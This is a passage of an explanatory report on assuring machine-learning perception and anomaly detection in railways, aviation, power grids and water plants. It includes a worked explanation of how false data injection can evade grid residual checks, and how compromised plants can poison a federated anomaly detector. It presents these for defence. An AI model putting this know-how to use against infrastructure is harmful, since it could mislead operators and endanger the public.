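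The team's target allows one miss per 100 obstacles. It counts failures per obstacle because a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year. A fleet of 1,000 trains would then miss up to ten a year. The target is also feasible to test, since about 300 obstacles without a miss would demonstrate it with 95% confidence. The stricter target in the level crossing's assurance case required three million approaches. The 300 obstacles would have to represent real ones, and a detection should count only if it comes early enough for the train to brake. A detector could find every person on the track at 200 m, and so score 100% recall, but still be too late for a train travelling at 120 km/h to stop.

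### The architecture and its plausibility checks

Several detectors search camera and LiDAR data for people and large objects. In Zeller's outline, one LiDAR detector uses no machine learning, so it is less likely to make the same errors as the neural networks. Another network finds the rails in the camera image. The system combines their location with satellite positioning and a digital map to work out which part of the scene the train will pass through, so that it can ignore a person on the platform and brake for one between the rails.

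A fusion stage then merges the detections into one model of the surroundings. It updates each object's position with every new measurement and keeps a running estimate of whether the object exists and what it is. The design combines two simple rules. Under an OR rule, one detector is enough to report an obstacle, and under an AND rule, several must agree. Suppose that two detectors each miss 5% of obstacles and each raise a false alarm at one clear crossing in 1,000, independently of each other:

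| Rule | Obstacles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 5% | 1 in 1,000 |
| OR | 0.25% | 2 in 1,000 |
| AND | 9.75% | 1 in 1 million |

Only the OR rule meets the 1% target, and only while the detectors fail independently. If a fifth of the first detector's misses have a cause that also makes the second detector miss, the two together miss 0.05 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 1.2% of obstacles, above the target. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), a study of driverless freight trains, also relies on independence between redundant channels to lower the failure probability.

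Symbolic checks come after fusion. A component called the High Level Supervisor checks whether the fused list of objects meets semantic and continuity conditions, and a separate monitor checks that the fusion stage has worked correctly. The continuity conditions resemble the temporal rules described earlier, and neither can reveal a person whom no detector ever reports.

A map can help detect when a perception network misses an object whose position is already known. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) describes a simulated train that is given the positions of the signals along its line. If the network reports no signal where the map has one, a safety shield blocks further movement and the train stops.

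The simulation also shows that a safety figure means little on its own. With neither the shield nor a second check on the evidence for each detection, the train was safe in 100% of runs because it stopped at the first stop signal the network wrongly detected and never moved on. With the shield, the three versions of the controller were safe in 82.8%, 80.4% and 63.0% of runs. Where the shield did not apply, the train could still run past a missed signal. No map lists the vans and pedestrians on the line, so this method does not extend to obstacles.

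### The safety argument and the assessor's verdict

The safe.trAIn team built its argument around a list of 22 "AI safety concerns", properties of machine learning that could make a system unsafe. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and applies it to the train. The team breaks each concern into goals for the specific use, turns each goal into a verifiable requirement, and collects evidence of whether it is met. For inaccurate data labels, for example, the evidence includes manual inspection, automatic checks and a measurement of how label errors affect the network. AMLAS uses a similar life cycle but does not start from a list of known weaknesses.

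Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, found suitable methods for most of the list but could not demonstrate that they had dealt with four concerns:

- Synthetic data: the team could not show that simulated images were close enough to real ones.
- Corner cases: it lacked methods to identify the rare situations within the operational design domain and show that the network handles them.
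- Uncertainty: the project did not address whether the network's doubts are reliable.
- Data drift: methods exist for detecting changed conditions in service, but the team did not apply them to the train.

These four include most of what makes an obstacle detector dangerous. A driverless train most needs reliable detection in rare situations, and the project tested its prototype mostly in simulation.

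The team also tested whether the concepts "vehicle on rail" and "human on rail" influenced the class "obstacle" in its networks. The two concepts received identical scores, and Zeller concludes that the network was responding to a context common to both. If that context is the rails, the network may have learned to recognise obstacles partly by their surroundings, a problem similar to the misgrounded concepts in the driving examples.

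Röhrig, the assessor, concluded from the first tests that detection was not yet good enough for the intended use. He also found the safety case unconvincing in many respects. He criticised the choice of acceptance thresholds and the number and representativeness of the tests. He doubted the value of heat maps that show which parts of an image influenced the network, because interpreting them is so subjective. He does not report a measured recall to compare with the 1% target.

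The project's own accounts conflict on redundancy. Meller and colleagues write that the architecture explicitly combines detection with and without AI. Röhrig writes that the project considered such dissimilar paths but did not implement them, and that it is unclear whether combining the components improved detection at all. Both may be right, since the design includes the independent path, but Meller and colleagues list only AI-based detectors and several kinds of fusion in the prototype. An assessor can give credit for the independent path only if engineers have built and tested it.

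Röhrig still considers the method promising if someone carries it out more fully. One useful result is an extra section of the safety report, nicknamed "Section 2½", for dangerous failures that testers have found but developers cannot remove without causing new ones. Safety reports for ordinary railway software have no equivalent section, because engineers are expected to correct known dangerous faults.

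### Trials on real track

AutomatedTrain, a project involving Deutsche Bahn, Siemens Mobility and other partners, continues this work on real trains. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, Deutsche Bahn's digital railway programme, the project aims for driverless shunting and stabling, in which empty trains run between a depot or siding and the station where their service begins. The partners have equipped two prototypes, a Siemens Mireo regional train and a Stuttgart suburban train, and planned to present results at the InnoTrans trade fair in September 2026. Siemens Mobility and Bosch Engineering are each developing an obstacle detection system.

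Starting with empty trains at 25 km/h is sensible. They put no passengers at risk and need only about 45 m to stop, so the cameras do not have to recognise a person 800 m away. For the same reason, success at this speed is weak evidence that the system would work on a regional service at 120 km/h.

According to Railway International's *Siemens Mobility Achieves Milestone in AutomatedTrain Rail Project*, the Mireo tests covered automated dispatch, running on the line and stabling in the depot. A Siemens executive quoted by Global Railway Review considers the tests proof that fully automated driving on open railways is feasible. According to the same article, approval is still to come. Showing that a train can drive itself also does not establish how often it would miss an obstacle.

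### Design assurance in aviation

Aircraft certification starts from the consequences of a failure. Each function receives a design assurance level (DAL), and DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, sets more objectives for the developer at higher levels. For large aeroplanes the scheme looks like this:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Acceptable frequency per flight hour | DO-178C objectives |
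|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
| E | None | No limit | 0 |

As on the railways, the frequencies apply to the failure of a whole function, and the objectives are used in place of a software failure rate, which nobody can measure.

Many objectives depend on tracing code to requirements. Suppose the landing gear warning is required to sound below 150 m if the wheels are up. A programmer writes the code for this, a reviewer traces each line to the requirement, and testers show that their tests run every line. Code that serves no requirement is then easy to find, and someone has to justify or delete it.

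A trained network breaks this chain in three places, which Thomas and Conrad take from a 2021 analysis by Dmitriev and colleagues:

- Traceability: the network's behaviour lies in millions of numbers set by training, and nobody can point to the ones that implement "detect a runway in rain".
- Coverage: the program that runs the network has a simple structure, so a single random image can exercise most of its code. Full coverage then reveals almost nothing about untested behaviour.
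- Verification: reviewers cannot read the numbers and judge whether they are correct. Tests can meet only part of this objective.

Thomas and Conrad suggest dividing the operational design domain into many small ones, such as "wet runway at dusk, 2 to 3 km away", each with its own requirement, training images and tests. This restores some traceability, but from the requirement to the data instead of to the code. It does not solve structural coverage, for which they know of no accepted measure. They also mention overarching properties, a different approach to certification that replaces the long list of objectives with an argument that the system does what its users intend, does it correctly and has no harmful side effects.

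### EASA's rules and the joint standard

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has approached machine learning in stages, based on how much the human still does. At Level 1 the software assists a person, at Level 2 the two work as a team, and at Level 3 the software acts largely on its own. In its March 2024 guidance, which covers Levels 1 and 2, EASA asks developers to justify their data, their training process and their claim that the network will work on new inputs. EASA calls this approach learning assurance.

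The guidance therefore does not cover the most important case here, a network operating with no person there to correct its errors. For this reason, Röhrig rejected applying EASA's acceptance criteria to driverless trains, where obstacle detection has to replace the driver completely.

In November 2025, EASA published its first proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07, and invited comments until February 2026. It planned a second proposal to apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

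The detailed method is to come from a joint committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics. The committee began in 2019 by asking why the existing standards could not be relied on for AI, and SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* sets out the gaps. The resulting standard, numbered ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe, covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems that contain machine learning.

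The committee missed its target of publishing the standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, by the end of 2024. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation at a meeting of the US Federal Aviation Administration, gave June 2026 as the new target. No announcement has been found that the standard has been published or that EASA has adopted its rules, though either may have happened by late 2026. EUROCAE gave a later target, mid-2027, for reports with supporting information and reports on reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error.

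### Checking a runway against its own geometry

In vision-based landing, a symbolic check can draw on a well-known environment, because airports publish the position, length and width of every runway. Software can calculate the aircraft's position from points that a network finds in the image, as in the simulated landings of Li and colleagues. If those points are the runway's four corners, they supply eight image coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns. The two extra values allow the software to test whether the corners are consistent with each other.

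Take a runway 3,000 m long and 45 m wide, seen from 2,000 m before its near end by a camera with 2,000 pixels per radian. The width in pixels is 45 × 2,000 divided by the distance:

| | True width in the image | Reported width | Distance calculated from the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near end | 45 pixels | 50 pixels | 1,800 m |
| Far end | 18 pixels | 18 pixels | 5,000 m |

The network has misplaced one near corner of the runway by 5 pixels. Its output gives a runway length of 5,000 − 1,800 = 3,200 m, but the published length is 3,000 m, so the software can reject the estimate without using another instrument.

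The test works only if the corners are usually very accurate. An error of one pixel at the far end would shift its calculated distance by almost 300 m, more than the discrepancy in this example. Valentin, Katz and colleagues addressed this in a 2025 paper on runway detection. Their network estimates the uncertainty of each corner to sub-pixel precision, and a consistency test adapted from satellite navigation receivers rejects faulty results. They evaluated the system on runway images but did not use it to land an aircraft.

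Geometric checks cannot detect an error that moves all four corners together. If the network mistakenly detects a parallel runway of the same size 400 m to the side, the corners still agree with each other. Satellite navigation, accurate to a few metres, would reveal the mistake. The altimeter provides another comparison, since an aircraft on a normal 3-degree approach should be about 105 m above the runway at a distance of 2,000 m.

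Airbus has gone furthest in flight testing. Its ATTOL project, completed in 2020, made more than 500 flights with an A350 airliner. About 450 of them collected video, and six test flights of the automatic system each included five take-offs and landings. Like Li and colleagues' 30 simulated landings, these are too few to establish a low failure rate, even if all of them went perfectly. The project showed that image recognition can guide an airliner, but a Level A function would need evidence from elsewhere.

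### What the two sectors can check, and what they have approved

Both sectors can compare perception with things that do not move:

| | Railways | Aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Known structure | Track, signals and posts on a map | Surveyed runways, satellite positions, altitude |
| Dangerous objects on no map | People, vehicles and fallen trees | Vehicles on the runway, birds, aircraft without transponders |
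| Basis of acceptance | A safety case, judged against a code of practice, a similar system or a risk estimate | Objectives for each design assurance level |
| Position on machine learning | EN 50716 advises against it from SIL 1 upwards | EASA guidance for systems that assist or work with people |
| Usual safe response | Brake to a stop | Climb away and try again, or divert |

Perception is easier for a landing aircraft than for a train, because the aircraft's neural network only has to find a runway of known size in a known place, and other instruments measure the same position. A train's network has to find objects that nobody has listed in advance, often at distances where there is no second source of information. However, a train can usually stop if the network's output is uncertain, whereas an aircraft that abandons a landing still has to land somewhere.

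No regulator in either sector is publicly known to have approved neural perception for a role where its failure alone could cause a fatal accident. Röhrig wrote in September 2025 that he knew of no obstacle detection system that completely replaces the train driver, and that EN 50716 had, if anything, strengthened the railways' reservations. Most of the automation that regulators have accepted does not need neural perception in such a role. Garmin's emergency landing system for small aircraft, certified in 2020, finds the runway by satellite navigation, and driverless metros keep obstacles off the track.

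## Power, water and roadside systems

Airports publish the dimensions of their runways, so software can reject a runway corner detected in the wrong place. Power grids and water plants allow many more checks of this kind, because their owners have drawings of every line, pipe and pump, and the physics connecting them is well known. Most perception systems there also use meter readings and valve positions instead of images, so the software starts with numbers that already have a name and a unit.

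### Automation that stays in one place

Automatic controllers open valves, start pumps and adjust generators. Engineers call the computers that run such equipment operational technology. Drones and wheeled robots inspect power lines, tanks and gauges. Fixed sensors beside roads and railways warn vehicles of hazards or check that a level crossing is clear.

Much of this automation is decades old and involves no learning. Where AI is used, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, predictive models typically run close to the equipment to detect anomalies or forecast maintenance, while large language models mostly run in the business network.

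How much a person can do about a fault depends on how much time there is to respond. If the water in a tank is 300 mm below the rim and rising by 0.5 mm a second, it will overflow in ten minutes, so an operator has time to investigate an alarm before acting. When a large power station fails, the grid's frequency starts to fall within seconds, and only automatic equipment can respond in time. A grid also has no safe state comparable to a stopped train.

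### How a grid catches a bad meter

Grid operators rely on state estimation, in which software calculates the flows and voltages that best fit the meter readings and the circuit equations. The difference between a reading and its fitted value is called the residual, and *PowerFDNet* (2022) explains how software uses large residuals to detect bad readings.

In an invented example, line A brings power into a substation and lines B and C take it out. Ignoring losses, A must equal B plus C. The true flows are 100, 60 and 40 MW, but the meter on C wrongly reads 55. The software looks for flows that satisfy the equation with the smallest sum of squared residuals, which spreads the 15 MW discrepancy evenly:

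| Meter | Reading (MW) | Estimate (MW) | Residual (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 105 | −5 |
| B | 60 | 55 | +5 |
| C | 55 | 50 | +5 |

The squares add up to 75. If each meter has a standard error of 1 MW, meters that work properly would produce a sum above 6.6 only about once in 100 calculations, so the software raises an alarm. At that threshold, an estimator that runs every minute would raise about 14 false alarms a day.

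One spare measurement is enough to detect an error here, but not to identify the faulty meter, because the three residuals are equally large. Adding a second meter on C, which reads 40 MW, makes that possible. The estimates become 103, 57 and 46 MW, and the residuals are −3 for A, +3 for B, +9 for the original meter on C and −6 for the new one. Without the original meter on C, the other three readings fit perfectly, so that meter is the faulty one.

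### False readings that satisfy the equations

In 2009, Liu, Ning and Reiter showed that an attacker who knows the grid's equations can falsify readings without changing any residual. In the example, all four meters are accurate until the attacker adds 15 MW to the reading on A and to both readings on C. The readings become 115, 60, 55 and 55 MW, which balance exactly, although line C still carries 40 MW.

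*Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) gives the general argument. Let z be the list of readings, x̂ the estimated state of the grid, and H the matrix that calculates what each meter should read in a given state. The attacker chooses any false change c and adds Hc to the readings. The estimate moves to x̂ + c, and the residuals are:

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

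These are the residuals from before the attack.

To avoid an alarm, the attacker has to alter every meter that the false flow affects. Suppose the attacker can alter only the two meters on C. The readings are then 100, 60, 55 and 55, and the residuals are −6, +6, +3 and +3. The software raises an alarm, but the largest residuals belong to the two meters that were not altered. If it discards the meter on A as faulty, the remaining three readings are consistent with the false 55 MW. A tamper-proof meter on C would help, provided the software gives its reading priority over the others.

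The same thing can happen without an attacker. If a shared calibration error makes every meter read 10% high, the readings are 110, 66, 44 and 44, and they still balance. For a similar reason, a runway detector's output passes its geometric check when an error shifts all four corners together.

The example uses linear equations, but those of a real alternating-current grid are nonlinear. Xiao and Weng (2026) show in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* that the limit applies there too. They used data to construct false readings that obey the power-flow relations, and residual tests may fail to distinguish these from normal readings. They call for additional defences that do not depend on consistency between measurements.

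A learned detector might flag 55 MW as unusual for line C at that hour, though an attacker could choose a more typical value. *A Rule-Aware Prompt Framework for Structured Numeric Reasoning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses a language model, prompted with the grid's readings and operating rules, to flag and explain anomalies. The explanations could help an operator, but the model still depends on the readings it receives.

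### Tank and pump rules on the SWaT testbed

Most published tests for water treatment use Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working plant built for research in Singapore. *Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems aided by Machine Learning* (2024) describes a plant of about 90 square metres with six stages, from raw water intake to reverse osmosis and membrane cleaning. Its operators recorded data from 51 sensors and actuators over seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks.

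Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, use two kinds of physical rule, often called invariants:

- The level in a tank must change at the rate that the metered inflow and outflow imply.
- A running pump must pass roughly its usual flow, and a stopped pump must pass none.

If inflow to a hypothetical tank with a floor area of 2 m² exceeds outflow by 1 litre per second, the tank gains 5 litres in five seconds and its level should rise by 2.5 mm. In one of the recorded attacks, the level reading fell by 1 mm per second while the tank was filling. The same attack on the hypothetical tank would lower the reading by 5 mm in five seconds, leaving it 7.5 mm below the level calculated from the flow meters. A controller that relied on the reading might keep pumping until the tank overflowed.

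In another attack, the attacker turned off a pump, but a standby pump kept the water flowing. This violated the rule that no water flows when the first pump is off. A routine switch between pumps would probably violate it too, so a violation is not always dangerous.

A program learned the rules from normal recordings. It set each tolerance at 1.5 times the discrepancy exceeded by only one in 1,000 normal readings. The team counted 35 attacks after grouping the recorded data. Five rules detected 12 of them, and nine rules detected 20. Nijsse and colleagues also cite an earlier audit in which such rules detected 13 to 16 of 36 attacks.

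The rules miss attacks on stages with too few meters, and they miss changes small enough to pass as noise. How well they work also depends on the type of plant. On a boiler and steam-turbine testbed, the program found only three weak rules, which rejected nothing.

### Using the rules to protect a learned detector

Nijsse and colleagues use the rules mainly to protect a neural network. The network learns to reproduce normal readings and raises an alarm when it cannot reproduce the current ones. Several plants train it together without sharing their data, so a compromised plant could train it to treat an attack as normal. To prevent this, each plant must prove that its training data obey the rules.

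The team simulated ten plants, three of them compromised, by dividing up the SWaT recording. Without rule-based screening, recorded attacks disguised as normal data reduced the network's detection of the targeted attacks by 11.7 percentage points. Its overall score did not fall, so an operator watching only that score would have missed the drop. Screening with nine rules removed 82% of the loss.

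The screening rejected none of 25 normal data sets from SWaT, a second water testbed and a simulated city network. However, it rejects a set only if more than 1% of the readings break a rule. In the worst normal set from SWaT, 0.51% did, or about 24 readings in less than seven hours. If each set off a control-room alarm, operators would soon start ignoring the alarms.

### Counting attacks or counting seconds

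In *INVARLLM* (Abshari, Shi and colleagues, 2024), language models read the SWaT plant's documentation and proposed 80 relationships between its sensors and actuators. A statistical test on recorded data kept 38 of them as rules. The software then monitors the plant without a language model. It repeatedly fits each rule to the latest stretch of data, often 10 to 50 minutes long, and raises an alarm when the fit suddenly gets worse.

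The rules caught 29 of the 36 attacks. Abshari and colleagues count no false alarms, because each of the 22 alarms overlapped at least one attack. The result looks much worse when measured second by second, since the alarms covered only 22% of the time under attack and 57% of alarm time fell during normal operation.

One attack lasted more than ten hours and accounts for most of the attack time the detector missed. The detector reacts to changes in the data, so it raised alarms when this attack began and ended but not in between. Abshari and colleagues argue that operators need one alarm per attack, not one per second. That is reasonable for a staffed control room, but an automatic controller that treated the absence of an alarm as a sign of safety would return to normal operation in the middle of the attack.

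*Ti-iLSTM* (2026) describes a neural network that detects abnormal sequences in SWaT's data. The network missed 108 of 13,495 abnormal sequences and wrongly flagged 342 of 16,496 normal ones, or 2.1%. But 45% of the sequences in this test were abnormal, far more than any real plant would see. If one sequence in 10,000 were abnormal, the same error rates would produce about 207 false alarms for every abnormal sequence. CISA advises operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events.

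Which product looks best can also depend on the measure used. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* reports on a study in which the most accurate method did not catch the most attacks. In the same study, a detector based on a language model raised alarms almost constantly when monitoring parts of SWaT.

### How much has left the recording

*Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas, 2026) gives a language model a smaller role. The software first uses handwritten rules to check for four patterns, such as a frozen sensor or a rapidly switching valve. It consults the language model only when no rule applies, and the model's answer must follow a fixed format and be physically plausible.

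This system detected all four attacks in its test without a false alarm. However, the four attacks were of the types covered by its four rules, and the main test used only about 1,400 of SWaT's 449,920 records. Those records include roughly 20 minutes of normal operation, and even a detector that averages several false alarms an hour could run that long without one.

Other recent designs use symbols differently:

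- *SRLR* (2025) recovers a controller's logic as readable formulas, so that software can detect when the controller departs from it. Its tests used SWaT data and a grid's frequency control.
- *Data Driven Diagnosis for Large Cyber-Physical-Systems with Minimal Prior Information* (2025) traces symptoms through a graph of the plant to find the faulty part. It also used SWaT, and notes that suitable public data are scarce.
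- *ANSR-DT* (2025) combines a network's anomaly score with logical rules, after which a learned agent can choose a corrective action.

The SWaT recordings come from real pumps and water, which makes them better evidence than a simulation. But replaying them cannot show what happens after an alarm, when an operator or controller intervenes. Many teams have also tested on the same 36 attacks for years, and methods can become adapted to a familiar test.

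Running a detector on the plant itself is a stronger test. *Towards Systematically Deriving Defence Mechanisms from Functional Requirements of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) reports such a test of simple learned classifiers based on physical rules. The classifiers detected both attacks and raised no false alarms, but two attacks are a very small sample. It remains unclear whether any detector of this kind has protected a plant that supplies the public.

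### Sensors beside the crossing and robots on inspection

A sensor beside the level crossing has an easier task than the train's camera. It is a few metres from the van instead of 110 m, and its view hardly changes, so software can compare the scene with the empty crossing. Because the train's distance from the crossing is already known on board, the sensor only has to detect whether the crossing is occupied, and an error of 15 m in the van's range no longer matters.

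The direct equivalent of the tank rule here is that the number of vehicles on the crossing must equal the number that entered minus the number that left. If 12 have entered and 11 have left, one is still there, even if the radar doesn't detect it. Railway axle counters already use this principle to show whether a section of track is occupied.

Counting errors persist until someone resets the count. If the counter misses a vehicle leaving, it reports one that isn't there and delays the next train. If it misses a vehicle entering, it reports an empty crossing while the vehicle is still on it. The train should therefore proceed only if the count and the radar both indicate a clear crossing.

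The train must also treat a missing message as "unknown", since a broken radio link looks the same as a sensor with nothing to report. Suppose a "clear" message is valid for one second. The train covers 11 m in that time, so it needs a fresh message by the time it is 116 m from the crossing to keep its stopping distance of 105 m. The barriers must prevent a van from driving onto the crossing after that.

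Roadside sensors could also help cars by covering places the cars cannot see. A camera across the street might have detected the child behind the double-parked SUV in Santa Monica before she ran out. To use that detection, the car would need the child's position on a shared map and the time of the measurement.

Inspection robots can supply the independent measurement that many physical checks lack. If a robot's camera reads 6.2 bar on a pressure gauge while the plant's electronic sensor reports 4.1 bar, at least one reading is wrong. The robot can take another picture, so a misread gauge usually causes only a delay, unless a controller acts on the first reading.

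### The EU AI Act

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Its introductory text gives water-pressure monitoring as an example, but excludes components intended only for cybersecurity. The same anomaly detector could therefore be high-risk if a vendor sells it to prevent burst pipes, but not if it is sold only to detect cyberattacks.

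The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems include risk management, data governance, transparency and obligations after sale, according to CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*. The Act does not require symbolic checks, but physical rules and a log of violations could provide some of the evidence for risk management.

The EU postponed these duties in 2026 to give time for technical standards to be ready. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems that are high-risk because of their use, including those in critical infrastructure. The original date was 2 August 2026. For safety components in products that have their own EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*.

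Some public operators, possibly including municipal water suppliers, may have longer to comply. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, written before the proposal was adopted, gives a deadline of 2 August 2030 for public authorities.

Developers can collect field evidence before these dates. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Act lets providers test high-risk systems for critical infrastructure in real conditions, outside the supervised test environments known as sandboxes. Such trials could supply the results that SWaT recordings cannot.

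### Guidance for operators

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and partner agencies in the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK is voluntary. The agencies ask operators to consider first whether an established technology would do the job as well as AI.

The agencies state that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. This would still allow a language model to draft rules for engineers to test, as in Abshari and colleagues' system, but not to decide whether to shut a valve that protects people.

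For other kinds of AI, the agencies recommend limiting active control without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They want operators to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. They also want staff to practise checking AI output against other sensors and their own senses, and to keep the skills to run the plant without AI.

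Testing should begin on separate equipment and move to the working plant only when the results are good enough. Where possible, the plant should send data to the AI system without giving that system a permanent connection back, so that an attacker who takes over the AI system has no direct path to the pumps.

The agencies also acknowledge that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure, and that existing international AI standards mostly suit office computing. They leave open whether current methods for explaining a neural network's decisions are adequate for a plant. A violated tank rule is easier to explain because an operator can compare the tank level with the flow meter readings, but someone still has to find out which instrument is wrong.
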